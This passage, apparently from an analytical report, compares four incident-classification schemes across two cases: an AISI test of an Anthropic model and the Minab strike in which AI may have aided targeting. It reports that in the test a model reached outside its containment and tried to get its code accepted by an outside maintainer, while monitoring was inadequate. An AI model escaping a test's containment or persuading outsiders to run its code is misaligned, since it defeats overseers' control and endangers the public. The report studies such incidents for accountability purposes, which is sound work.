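| Agent-centric | Minab | A mistake, if AI contributed | The targeting software and its suppliers | Current data, and warnings when data are old |
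| Accountability-based | AISI test | Probably diffusion of responsibility | AISI and Anthropic together | Agree before a test who must contain it |
| Accountability-based | Minab | State weaponisation, on a literal reading | The US government and military | Publish the findings, and negotiate limits on AI in war |
| Process-based | AISI test | A weak fit: models improving faster than precautions | Developers and testers as a group | Common rules for risky tests |
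| Process-based | Minab | Pressure to choose targets faster, if evidence of it emerges | No single party | Agreed limits that apply to opponents too |
| Organisational and institutional | AISI test | Outdated risk assessment and inadequate monitoring | AISI | Restricted internet access and live monitoring |
| Organisational and institutional | Minab | Old intelligence, lost staff and ignored warnings | The Pentagon | Restore the checks, and make sure warnings reach the people who approve strikes |

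All four schemes classify the causes of harm, so none has a natural place for what prevented it. In the AISI case, a maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside a secure environment. Neither person worked for AISI or Anthropic. AISI wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. A more persuasive model might have got its code accepted, which would have made the incident far more serious without changing its category.

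The classifications of the AISI test are also much better supported than those of the Minab strike. AISI published its first account a week after discovering the attack, and its researchers could rerun the same model with different information to see what changed its behaviour. Nobody can rerun the decisions behind Minab. Nearly nine months after the strike, the public still depended on what officials had told journalists, and one released document could move the case to a different row of the table.
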